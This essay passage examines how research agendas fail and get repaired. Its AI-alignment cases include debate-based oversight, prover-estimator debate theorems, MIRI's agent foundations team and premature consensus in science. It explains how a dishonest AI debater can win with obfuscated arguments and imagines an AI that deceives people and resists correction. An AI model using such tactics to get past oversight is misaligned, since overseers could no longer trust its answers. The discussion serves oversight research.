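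They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. In a simplified version of their example, the debaters discuss a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two different primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but can't tell which one without finding the factor.

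If the factor is equally likely to be in any range, the honest debater has a 10% chance of picking the right one. The dishonest debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones. After three rounds, the honest debater has a 0.1% chance of still pursuing the error. Otherwise, the judge sees it attacking a true claim.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this trick, since the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to spot, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every question they were studying. In their recipe, the debater defends a false claim F by picking a claim A that has an even chance of being true, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there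 are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step being correct. Whether the argument is honest or not, one debater says an error is unlikely and the other says there is probably one somewhere. An expert with years of experience solving such problems may sense that something is wrong, but a layperson has no way to check that feeling.

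The researchers concluded that a judge could trust a debate only if the argument was small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it contained many errors. They believed that many important decisions lack such an argument.

### Christiano's test

A few months later, in *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described a strict way of judging proposals. He alternates between thinking of a method for training a safe AI and thinking of a story in which that method produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. He rules the method out if he finds one plausible story, even an unlikely one, and he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it contradicts something known.

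This saves time, because people can invent a failure story much faster than they can find out how a method behaves in practice. A method that survives should also work whatever future AI turns out to be like. Christiano put the chance of finding one at 25–50%. If every method failed, he hoped to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment is impossible in the worst case, which he would also count as a success.

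Debate would have failed this test in 2020. Suppose an AI proposes a harmful plan and defends it with an obfuscated argument. Its opponent knows the plan is harmful but cannot show where the argument goes wrong, so the judge approves the plan and training rewards the AI for proposing it. Nothing known at the time ruled this out, and people had already won debates in much this way. Christiano wrote in the comments on his essay that debate probably could not handle very large arguments, partly because of the problems in Barnes's report, and that those problems should have been obvious in advance.

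He also objected that a model may learn how the world works from an enormous number of videos, in a process too complex to break into pieces that debaters could argue about. By 2021 he was working on a different method, imitative generalization, in which training searches for an explanation of the data that people can understand and use to make the same predictions.

Christiano says Irving never worried about such problems as much as he did, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. Irving later co-wrote the repair.

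Christiano's test applies to a single method rather than a whole agenda. After ruling a method out, he looks for another that avoids the failure, which may be a repaired version of the first. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked him how bad a failure story must be to justify switching, and Christiano said that there were no "clean lines" between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. A researcher can therefore use the test to stop defending a faulty version. But a funder who used it to close agendas would have stopped paying for debate more than four years before the repair.

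The test is also easier on critics than on people who propose methods. Christiano's first story against imitative generalization involved an AI that simulated the world atom by atom. He then noticed that this was impossible, since the simulation would have to include the computer it was running on. He repaired the story by substituting an AI that uses a simpler but still alien model of the world, and concluded that the basic problem remained. Such leniency makes sense if one missed failure could be catastrophic, but it means that objections to a method may never run out.

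### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate (2024), an earlier response to obfuscated arguments, made the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. In the programming example, the first AI would have to document how every piece of the code works. This deals with the problem but gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that nobody has to produce or read the whole argument.

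Brown-Cohen and colleagues still split claims into subclaims, but they changed what each debater has to do. One AI is now the prover and the other is the estimator.

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how the subclaims depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
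4. The prover splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.
5. If the prover was right about the direction of an error, it wins points in proportion to the error's size. If it was wrong, it loses points in the same way. Later rounds count for more.

Until the last round, the scoring compares the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the claim's parts, so the prover wins points by showing that these are inconsistent. In the last round, the scoring compares the estimator's probability with the human's judgement.

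In the example of the large number, the estimator no longer has to find the factor. Its answer can be that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Suppose the prover picks a claim and objects that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if the claim is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. To do better, the dishonest prover would have to locate the factor, which it can do no better than its opponent.

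The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of successive times the debaters split a claim, and let ρ (rho) measure how fragile the prover's argument is, with higher values meaning more fragile.

- **Completeness:** if an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim and has an argument with fragility ρ, it can expect to score at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. (There may be exceptions on a small share of questions.)
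- **Soundness:** for any prover, there is an estimator that holds its average score to at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where s is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The margin η can be as small as anyone likes, but a smaller margin requires more computing power.

For example, if ρ is 4 and d is 2, an honest prover can score at least 1/64. Against a good estimator, a prover that is right only half the time can score at most 1/128 plus the margin. So the people running the training could tell from the prover's average score whether it was giving correct answers.

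### Which arguments are stable enough

The precise condition, called ρ-stability, applies to each split of a claim into subclaims. If every subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the claim must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing between true and false.

Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug works, and 200 out of 300 do. Fifty of those 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Even if the errors are distributed in the most damaging way, each of the 200 studies must have a one-in-four chance of being wrong before the majority is sure to disappear, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 if 2,000 out of 3,000 studies found that the drug works.

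A proof of 100 steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, the proof is certain to contain an error, so ρ is 100. The prover could instead split the proof into halves, then quarters and so on, which lowers ρ to 2 at each split. But reaching single steps would take seven splits, and the score the prover could count on would fall to 1/2⁸, or 1/256. The work needed for a good estimator grows with 1/η², and the margin η would have to be smaller than that score, so the work would grow by a factor of at least 65,536. Checking all 100 steps would take far less work.

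According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the protocol saves effort over writing out the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in a split. But in their theorem, each extra subclaim multiplies the estimator's computation by roughly eight. The factor is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. These are upper limits, and a cleverer estimator might need much less. At present, though, the protocol needs many subclaims to be worthwhile, and with that many the estimator takes too much computation to be practical.

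An honest prover loses if its argument is too fragile, even though it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety. They think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on combining many rough judgements very precisely. The prover also needs only one stable argument, and training would encourage it to look for one.

Robust arguments are roughly the ones that Barnes and Christiano had already said a judge could trust, so the repair recovers little of what they thought debate had lost. It mainly changes which mistakes happen. In 2020 a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument. A good estimator can prevent this under the new rules, but the process also rejects some true answers.

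This would probably not satisfy Christiano, because his test also rules out uncompetitive methods. If many useful answers have only fragile arguments behind them, a company that trained its AI by debate would fall behind one that trained more carelessly.

### What remains untested

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by adjusting its probabilities over many rounds against a fixed prover, until the prover cannot distinguish them from the truth, whereas real training would change the estimator and the prover at the same time. The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover could still lie on a few rare ones, possibly including the most important. Completeness requires the prover to know the answer to every subclaim, which is a demanding requirement for a system that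 may have learned its answers by spotting patterns.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments on simpler kinds of debate. Human and AI judges were more accurate when two AIs argued for opposite answers than when a single AI argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. These results support debate in general but provide little evidence on whether the new protocol stops obfuscated arguments.

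*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026) raises a doubt about stability. It describes a related protocol for questioning an AI repeatedly from the same saved state. The protocol also assumes that answers are robust. In the paper's experiments on small images, the answer depended on a majority of many partial views, and at the largest sizes the prover did about 60 times as much work as a direct calculation. The paper acknowledges that in such cases a judge could estimate the answer from a random sample of views, without any prover.

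The same applies to the drug. A judge could read a few dozen of the 300 studies, chosen at random, and get a good idea of what most of them found. Debate would still help if a single study was too difficult for the judge to assess, so it may be most useful for questions with plenty of evidence where each piece is hard to evaluate.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that when the honest opponent in a debate is efficient, a protocol with a single prover can give the same guarantees. In that case, the second debater may matter less as a rival than as a tool the judge could run itself. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still disclose information it shouldn't through what it writes.

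### What agent foundations looked for

Agent foundations starts from a different assumption, roughly that people need a mathematical theory of agents before they can safely build very capable ones. The agenda became MIRI's main focus in 2013.

One of its questions is how an AI that rewrites itself or builds a more intelligent successor can trust the result. The AI cannot predict in detail what the successor will do, so it has to rely on general principles, such as an understanding of the successor's goals. Abram Demski, who worked on the team, calls this the problem of tiling agents. He wants to find conditions under which an AI would preserve the properties that make it safe, and conditions under which people could justifiably trust an AI.

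Researchers also questioned the textbook picture of an agent as separate from its environment, with fixed inputs and outputs. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between agent and environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Standard theories of learning often assume that one of the hypotheses the agent is considering is true, which is unrealistic for an agent smaller than the world it lives in. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid that assumption.

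The 2017 project that Soares gave up on was a different one, which relied more on engineering. In its 2020 update, MIRI called Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of the year.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The agent foundations team had stayed the same size, and MIRI had not tried to expand it. Later that year, MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

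### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI's statements mix several reasons, which bear on the core claim in different ways.

The first is lack of progress. In the strategy update, MIRI said that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed. This is weak evidence against the core claim, since even a correct theory of agents could take decades to work out. Outsiders also found it hard to judge how much progress MIRI had made. A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, who believed MIRI had deliberately kept most of its work private, asked for a list of recent outputs.

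MIRI said the team left because Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. In late 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AI would reach general human-level abilities, and their median answer was nine years. MIRI had by then been working on agent foundations for about ten years. So the deadline mattered mainly because progress had been slow. A group that had solved half its problems in the first ten years might have been encouraged to have nine more.

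The direction AI took could count against the agenda in two ways. MIRI's update mentions only the first, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. This suggested that dangerous AI might need few or no new ideas, which again made the time left seem shorter. The second is that the strongest systems turned out to be huge trained networks, to which theorems about idealised agents may not apply. This would be more damaging, because no amount of time would fix it. But Demski's question about trust applies to any AI that can build its own successor, whatever it is made of. The objection about trained networks is stronger against the 2017 project, which set out to avoid gradient descent.

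MIRI also thought policy work was a better use of its effort. Policymakers and the public had responded to warnings about AI more sensibly than it expected. It still considered policy very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed. She argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that its experience in agent foundations could help it develop frameworks for regulators.

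MIRI wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. A halt would give theorists the years they lacked, so if time had been the only problem, this goal should have made the team more valuable to MIRI. A commenter on the announcement asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the research, since somebody would have to use those years. A MIRI staff member replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the staff member thought it was good that the work existed. MIRI had considered hosting the team as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against it.

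So there was some doubt about the agenda itself, but MIRI's announcement did not explain that doubt. Another commenter asked for a postmortem. A footnote in the strategy update offers a clue, though it is about alignment research in general. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. On that view, the faulty assumption is that today's researchers can do the work, and the core claim could still be true.

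Demski blames secrecy, which is easier to change. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that he thought this had slowed it considerably. He planned to continue working on tiling agents more openly. ALTER, a research organisation in Israel, reported in 2024 that its American sister project had hired Appel to work on the mathematical theory of safe learning. MIRI abandoned most of its own work on the agenda, but others continued it, and some changed how they worked.

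MIRI now mostly does other things. In December 2024, it described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports on television appearances, shareable graphics and six papers on technical AI governance.

Christiano's test would not have helped MIRI decide. It requires a training method specific enough for someone to say how it would fail, and agent foundations had not yet produced one. An agenda can thus pass the test simply by being at an early stage.

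### Signs of a repairable fault

Comparing the two agendas suggests some signs that a fault is repairable, though each has exceptions.

One sign that a fault is repairable is that people can say exactly where it is. Barnes and Christiano could explain obfuscated arguments in a paragraph and produce them on demand, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew to replace the assumption that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. Soares had no such diagnosis of the 2017 project, so anyone trying to repair it had little indication of what to change.

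But a fault can appear in only one place and still lie in the core claim, as the error in Newton's theory about Mercury's orbit did. A widespread fault can also lie outside the core claim, if Cammarata is right that almost every neuron seemed unreadable only because of weak tools and old designs. A precise diagnosis makes it easier to look for a repair, but it does not guarantee that one exists.

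Another sign is that the repair has a justification apart from saving the agenda. Stability has one, because people have reason to distrust fragile arguments whether or not they use debate. The rule that debaters must give something up to choose a topic does not, because its only purpose was to stop them returning to the same points.

Physicists made a well-motivated repair to a theory that was beyond saving. After Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, the physicist George FitzGerald suggested in 1889 that objects moving through it shrink slightly along their direction of motion, by just enough to hide the ether's effect on the experiment. Oliver Heaviside had recently shown that the electric forces around a charge change when it moves, so FitzGerald reasoned that the forces that hold a solid together might change too. Physicists kept the formula for the shrinkage and, after Einstein,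 gave up the ether.

A third sign is that someone can check whether the repair works. The main theorem about prover-estimator debate failed such a check, but the failure was not fatal. The first version defined stability using the probability of one subclaim given others, which made the theorem wrong. Three of the paper's present authors found the error and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim separately.

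Passing a test is not conclusive either, since Priestley's identification of phlogiston with hydrogen passed its test but was false. A correct proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. Whether honest arguments are usually stable is an empirical question, and the physics problems from 2020 would be a good place to start. Researchers could give the new protocol the questions on which dishonest debaters had built obfuscated arguments, then count how often an honest prover finds a stable argument and how often a trained estimator keeps a dishonest prover from winning. If honest provers mostly lost, the theorem would still be true but of little use, and Barnes and Christiano would have been right about the limits of debate.

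Even that result could be fatal for one purpose and not for another. Christiano wanted a method that could draw out everything a model knows, so for him a protocol that rejects many true answers leaves the original problem largely unsolved. Someone who wanted debate to check only claims backed by plenty of evidence could accept it. Agent foundations has a harder condition to meet, because its plan works only if researchers finish enough of the theory before dangerous AI arrives. Repairing a theorem would not be enough if the work remained as slow as before.

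## The cost of agreeing too early

A field reaches a premature consensus when it agrees on one approach before the evidence justifies dropping the others. After MIRI parted with its agent foundations team, Demski and a few others continued the work elsewhere. If they had stopped too, the field might never have learned whether the theory was any good.

Agreement is justified once researchers have given the alternatives a fair test. Chemists had good grounds for choosing the oxygen theory by 1791, but much weaker ones in 1783. A consensus reached before then can be right, but only by luck.

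An approach can also be popular without any consensus. Suppose 100 researchers want to catch lying models, and 90 work on the tell group's detectors while 10 work on interrogation. If interrogation is better, the ten can still find that out and tell the rest. This holds even if all 100 believe detectors are more promising, because the ten can pursue interrogation without believing in it. The field reaches a premature consensus if the ten abandon interrogation after a couple of small, disappointing tests.

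### How sensible people can herd

A group can agree too early even if all its members reason well. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a survey of research on how beliefs spread, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles, then announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Each person hears the earlier announcements but never sees anyone else's marbles.

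Suppose you are fourth, you draw two blue marbles and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, so that person's marbles and yours together are either three of each color or four red and two blue, and you should already lean towards red. The second person would have said "red" even with your draw, so you learn little from that announcement, and less from the third. You say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if most of the marbles are blue. Economists call this an information cascade.

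In laboratory versions of the game, groups do waste information in roughly this way. Some players trust their own marbles over the crowd, which helps later players. But players also give too much weight to late announcements, which mostly repeat the early ones.

A student choosing an alignment agenda is in a similar position if she can see which agendas other people work on but not why. If twenty people work on detectors, she can't tell whether each of them decided independently or nineteen copied the first.

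The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that groups can make the wrong choice even when everyone sees everyone's results. Sharing the evidence as well as the choice therefore does not always prevent the mistake.

### Zollman's model

Zollman starts with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. Their confidence that the new treatment is better is 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only C and D try the new one. Everyone already knows how well the old treatment works, so only someone who uses the new one learns anything about which is better.

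The new treatment really is better, but C and D are unlucky. Each gets a result that would occur 40% of the time if the treatment were better and 60% of the time if it were worse. All four researchers share their results and update by Bayes' rule. D was the most confident, and her confidence falls to

0.66 × 0.4² / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.46.

The others fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tries the new one again and no further evidence can correct the mistake. The chance that both results are this unlucky is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

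If D had not heard about C's result, her confidence would have fallen only to about 0.56. She would have run another experiment and might have discovered that the treatment works.

To see whether this holds more generally, Zollman simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal:

1. The old method succeeds 50% of the time. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
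2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence that the new method is better.
3. In each round, she uses the method she thinks better 1,000 times.
4. She updates on her own results and those of the researchers she is connected to.
5. The simulation ends when everyone uses the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

He compared three networks. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results. In the wheel, one researcher is also connected to all the others. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

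Zollman then tested every possible network of up to six people. The more connections a network had, the less reliable it tended to be. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few connections that removing any one of those connections would have split the group in two. The five fastest networks connected every pair of people, or nearly every pair.

A run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once in a complete network but only some researchers in a sparse one, so others keep testing the new method. When only one researcher was still using the new method, the chance that nobody would be using it a round later was almost three times as high in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable six-person network.

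Also, the only lasting mistake the group can make is to abandon a new method that is better than the old one. If the old method is better, the group always ends up using it, because anyone who wrongly prefers the new method keeps testing it and eventually finds out. A researcher who wrongly gives up on the new method stops testing it, and so doesn't discover the mistake. This is a reason to require more evidence before the last person leaves an agenda than before the first person does.

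In 2010 Zollman extended the model to researchers who were unsure about both methods, and the three networks ranked in the same order. When he gave some groups very strong initial opinions, the complete network did best, because stubborn researchers kept testing both methods and benefited from seeing all the results. Stubborn researchers who saw few results often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs "transient diversity", which lasts long enough for researchers to test the alternatives but not forever.

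### How far the model applies

Zollman had written that the cycle would beat the complete network at any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the model with a much wider range of settings and found that the cycle's advantage usually disappeared. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the two networks differed in reliability by under 2% when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and did not differ when it succeeded 52.5% of the time.

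Large groups also gained little from sharing less. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle always found the better method and the complete network found it 99.12% of the time. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle took 1,977. The benefit of a sparse network was largest when there were few researchers, they collected little data each round, and the two methods were nearly equal. The complete network was never more reliable, but in most settings it was as reliable and much faster.

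Alignment seems to meet all three conditions for a hard problem. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. They were spread over many agendas, some of which depend on a handful of people. Experiments on large models are expensive, and the differences between rival methods are often small.

But in Zollman's model, misleading results are bad luck, and a field whose groups communicate little does well because the groups have different luck. The worst errors in alignment may be systematic. If tests on present models give the wrong idea about future ones, every group that relies on those tests will be misled in the same direction, however little the groups talk to one another, and more data of the same kind won't help.

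Isolation also has harms that Zollman's model leaves out, such as the loss of feedback that Demski complained about at MIRI. Rosenstock and colleagues also mention a later model in which some members are biased and try to win the others over, and well-connected groups do better. Companies that sell AI do much of the research on its safety, so this second model may suit alignment at least as well as Zollman's. His results help explain how a small field could lose a sound agenda, but they give researchers little reason to hide their findings from one another.

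### The missing historical example

In 2010, Zollman used stomach ulcers as his historical example. The gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria living in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that does not show the relevant bacteria well. According to the usual story, doctors then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and nobody took it seriously again until Marshall and Warren did decades later. If that story is right, Palmer's study was the unlucky result that reached everyone at once.

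Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much research on bacteria for Palmer to stop. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". Most researchers had apparently lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published anything.

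They may still have lost interest too early. One prominent supporter, Edward Rosenow, had blamed bacteria in the mouth, teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgically removing the infected parts. Others could not reproduce his experiments, and by 1940 his theory was in disrepute. Meanwhile, cutting a nerve that controls stomach acid seemed to cure patients. Rosenow's failure was evidence against his version of the theory, but weak evidence against the idea that other bacteria, in the stomach itself, were responsible.

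Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find a replacement for Zollman's example. When a striking result circulates widely, more people also see its flaws, and fields usually split into camps instead of giving up together. Their search covered only journal articles in English, so it might have missed some work on bacteria. Still, without a clear historical case, we have little idea how often fields abandon good theories in the way Zollman described.

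### What happens when a leader dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003. All were still active in research when they died, and half were 61 or younger.

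The researchers used an algorithm to find papers on similar topics to each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years of life. They counted each such set of papers as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while outsiders published 8.6% more. Within five years the outsiders' gain had made up for the collaborators' loss. The outsiders' gain was largest, about 38%, among papers that ended up in the most-cited 1% for their year, and there was hardly any gain among papers in the less-cited half. Outsiders worked on topics central to the subfield, but the growth came only from papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work.

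The dead scientists had rarely been in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. But fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators controlled access to funding or journals.

This is good evidence that a leader's presence can shape what other people work on, because the timing of deaths, especially sudden ones, has little to do with the state of the research. It doesn't show that the stars had been wrong, because a highly cited paper can be mistaken, and outsiders may have brought useful methods to a subfield whose main ideas were sound. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to sciences structured differently from the life sciences, where researchers cluster in small, partly separate subfields. Alignment has such clusters, but it is much younger, and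 its leading figures often abandon their own agendas in public, as Soares did in 2020.

### Whether large fields get stuck

A field can also get stuck without a dominant leader. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest that when too many papers appear, readers have no time to judge unfamiliar ideas on their merits, so they rely on work everyone knows, and so many new ideas compete for attention that none gets enough.

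They tested this on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. They measured the correlation between the rankings of a subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, where 1 would mean no change. They also measured whether a new paper was disruptive, which roughly means that later researchers cited it without also citing the older work it built on.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
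|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's top 50 and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that were disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers among the most disruptive 5% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The few new papers that became famous in large fields also did so faster. Among papers published in 1980 that reached the most-cited 0.1% of their field, the climb typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year and less than a year in a field with 100,000. Researchers in the large fields were evidently not discovering good papers gradually by reading one another's references.

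Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* considers another explanation, that agreement makes a field large rather than the reverse. A young field may try many directions, settle on a fruitful one, and grow as a result. Chu and Evans still found differences between fields of different sizes after accounting for the passage of time, but they say they cannot rule out other causes.

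Even if size is the cause, citations show only that people keep returning to the same papers, which they would also do if those papers were right. Biologists, for instance, still cite the standard methods for analysing proteins because the methods work.

Alignment by itself is nearer in size to the small fields than to the large ones. But many alignment researchers also read and publish in machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. A theorist whose work fits neither literature well could suffer from the crowding in machine learning without gaining many readers in alignment.

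### The perceptron controversy

AI research had a famous dispute over whether a field gave up too soon. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple images. Each of its detectors produced a yes-or-no output from part of an image. The machine multiplied each output by a weight adjusted during training, added up the results and output yes if the total passed a threshold.

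In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such machines could not do some apparently easy tasks. The simplest example has two inputs, and the machine must answer yes when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The machine then has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the answer is no, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, the answer is yes, so a > t.
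- With only the second on, the answer is yes, so b > t.
- With both on, the answer is no, so a + b ≤ t.

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is also greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. For example, to tell whether an image contains an odd number of black dots, a perceptron needs at least one detector that looks at every point in the image, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations.

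The proofs were correct, but they covered machines with only one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer easily solves the two-input problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and the machine outputs yes if the first is active and the second is not. The difficulty was that nobody had a good general method of training several layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that in their "intuitive judgment" adding layers would be sterile, but they called finding out whether they were right an important problem.

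The proofs in *Perceptrons* refuted the auxiliary assumption that one trainable layer is enough, but not the core claim that networks of simple units can learn difficult tasks from examples. Many people nevertheless came to believe that the book had proved neural networks a dead end.

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that researchers partly constructed the familiar story, in which a proof ended neural network research, after the fact. Before 1969, some of the main neural network groups had already had trouble training networks with several layers and had begun moving to other work. The rival approach, which programmed computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, was attracting money and looked more promising. Neural networks were already losing ground to it when *Perceptrons* was published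 in 1969, and the book helped to settle the contest.

A few researchers carried on, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. In 1974 Paul Werbos described the missing training method in his doctoral thesis, but few people noticed. The method, now called backpropagation, works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. It became widely known in 1986 through the work of David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, and companies still use it to train AI models.

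The field therefore agreed too early, in the sense that a theorem about single-layer networks could not justify giving up on networks with several layers. It is less certain how much progress this delayed. Computers in the 1970s were far too slow for the networks that later succeeded, so more researchers might have produced little for years. But the neglect of Werbos's thesis was a clear loss, and it shows that when few researchers remain on an agenda, a published repair can go largely unused.

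### The cost of staying too long

Critics of Alzheimer's research make the opposite complaint, that the field agreed too early. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the disease begins when amyloid, a sticky protein fragment, builds up in the brain. They had good evidence. Some families carry a mutation in the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and members with the mutation develop the disease unusually young. Drug companies spent the next decades trying to block or remove amyloid, but one large trial after another failed to help patients.

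Supporters had an explanation each time. Perhaps the drug had removed too little amyloid, or the wrong form of it, or the patients had received it too late. Any of these explanations could have been true, but together they looked to critics like a degenerating programme. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical publication STAT that scientists with other theories said they had struggled to get grants, publish papers and win promotion because so many influential people believed in amyloid.

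Then some of the repairs began to work. In 2022 the companies Eisai and Biogen reported a trial of lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid, in 1,795 people at an early stage of the disease. After 18 months, the treated group had worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of impairment, and the placebo group by 1.66. The drug also caused swelling or bleeding in some patients' brains, and many doctors doubt that patients would notice a difference of 0.45 points.

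If everyone had given up on amyloid in 2016, after years of failures, nobody would have obtained this result. The result supports the idea that amyloid contributes to the disease and that earlier treatment helps. But we can't tell whether amyloid deserved so large a share of the money for 30 years without knowing what the other theories would have produced with better funding.

If Begley's sources are right, amyloid researchers' persistence did most of its harm by crowding out alternatives, and a premature consensus does harm in the same way. A field can let a hundred people stay with a failing approach and lose only their time and salaries, provided it also funds others to try something else. Zollman's model overestimates how fast such a field corrects itself, because its researchers accept bad results at face value, while real researchers can attribute them to the wrong dose.

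### Whether alignment has agreed too early

*The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth's essay on the drunk under the streetlight, is the best-known accusation that alignment has settled on the wrong work. It tells a story about Alice and Bob, in which funders reward whoever has visible results, and also suggests how individuals end up on easy problems. Wentworth imagines a newcomer, Carol, working on how to get a model to reveal what it knows. She realises that a capable system might tamper with the sensors people use to check it, and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to begin, so within seconds she turns back to something easier, and she justifies the choice afterwards. She may say, for instance, that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem.

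He also thinks that a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will prefer the adviser whose safety theory seems to allow it, and that the company will then spread an even more convenient version of that theory. He also blames recruitment through university clubs, which he thinks attract students who lack the technical background to make progress on the hard problems.

These explanations differ from Zollman's. His researchers abandon a good method because they have seen misleading evidence about it. Carol has seen no evidence, and Bob's funders have seen evidence about the wrong thing. More data would eventually help Zollman's researchers, but it could make matters worse for Bob's funders, who would see more small successes.

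Wentworth concedes that selection pressures would favour easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on, so the existence of these pressures cannot show that the field has chosen badly.

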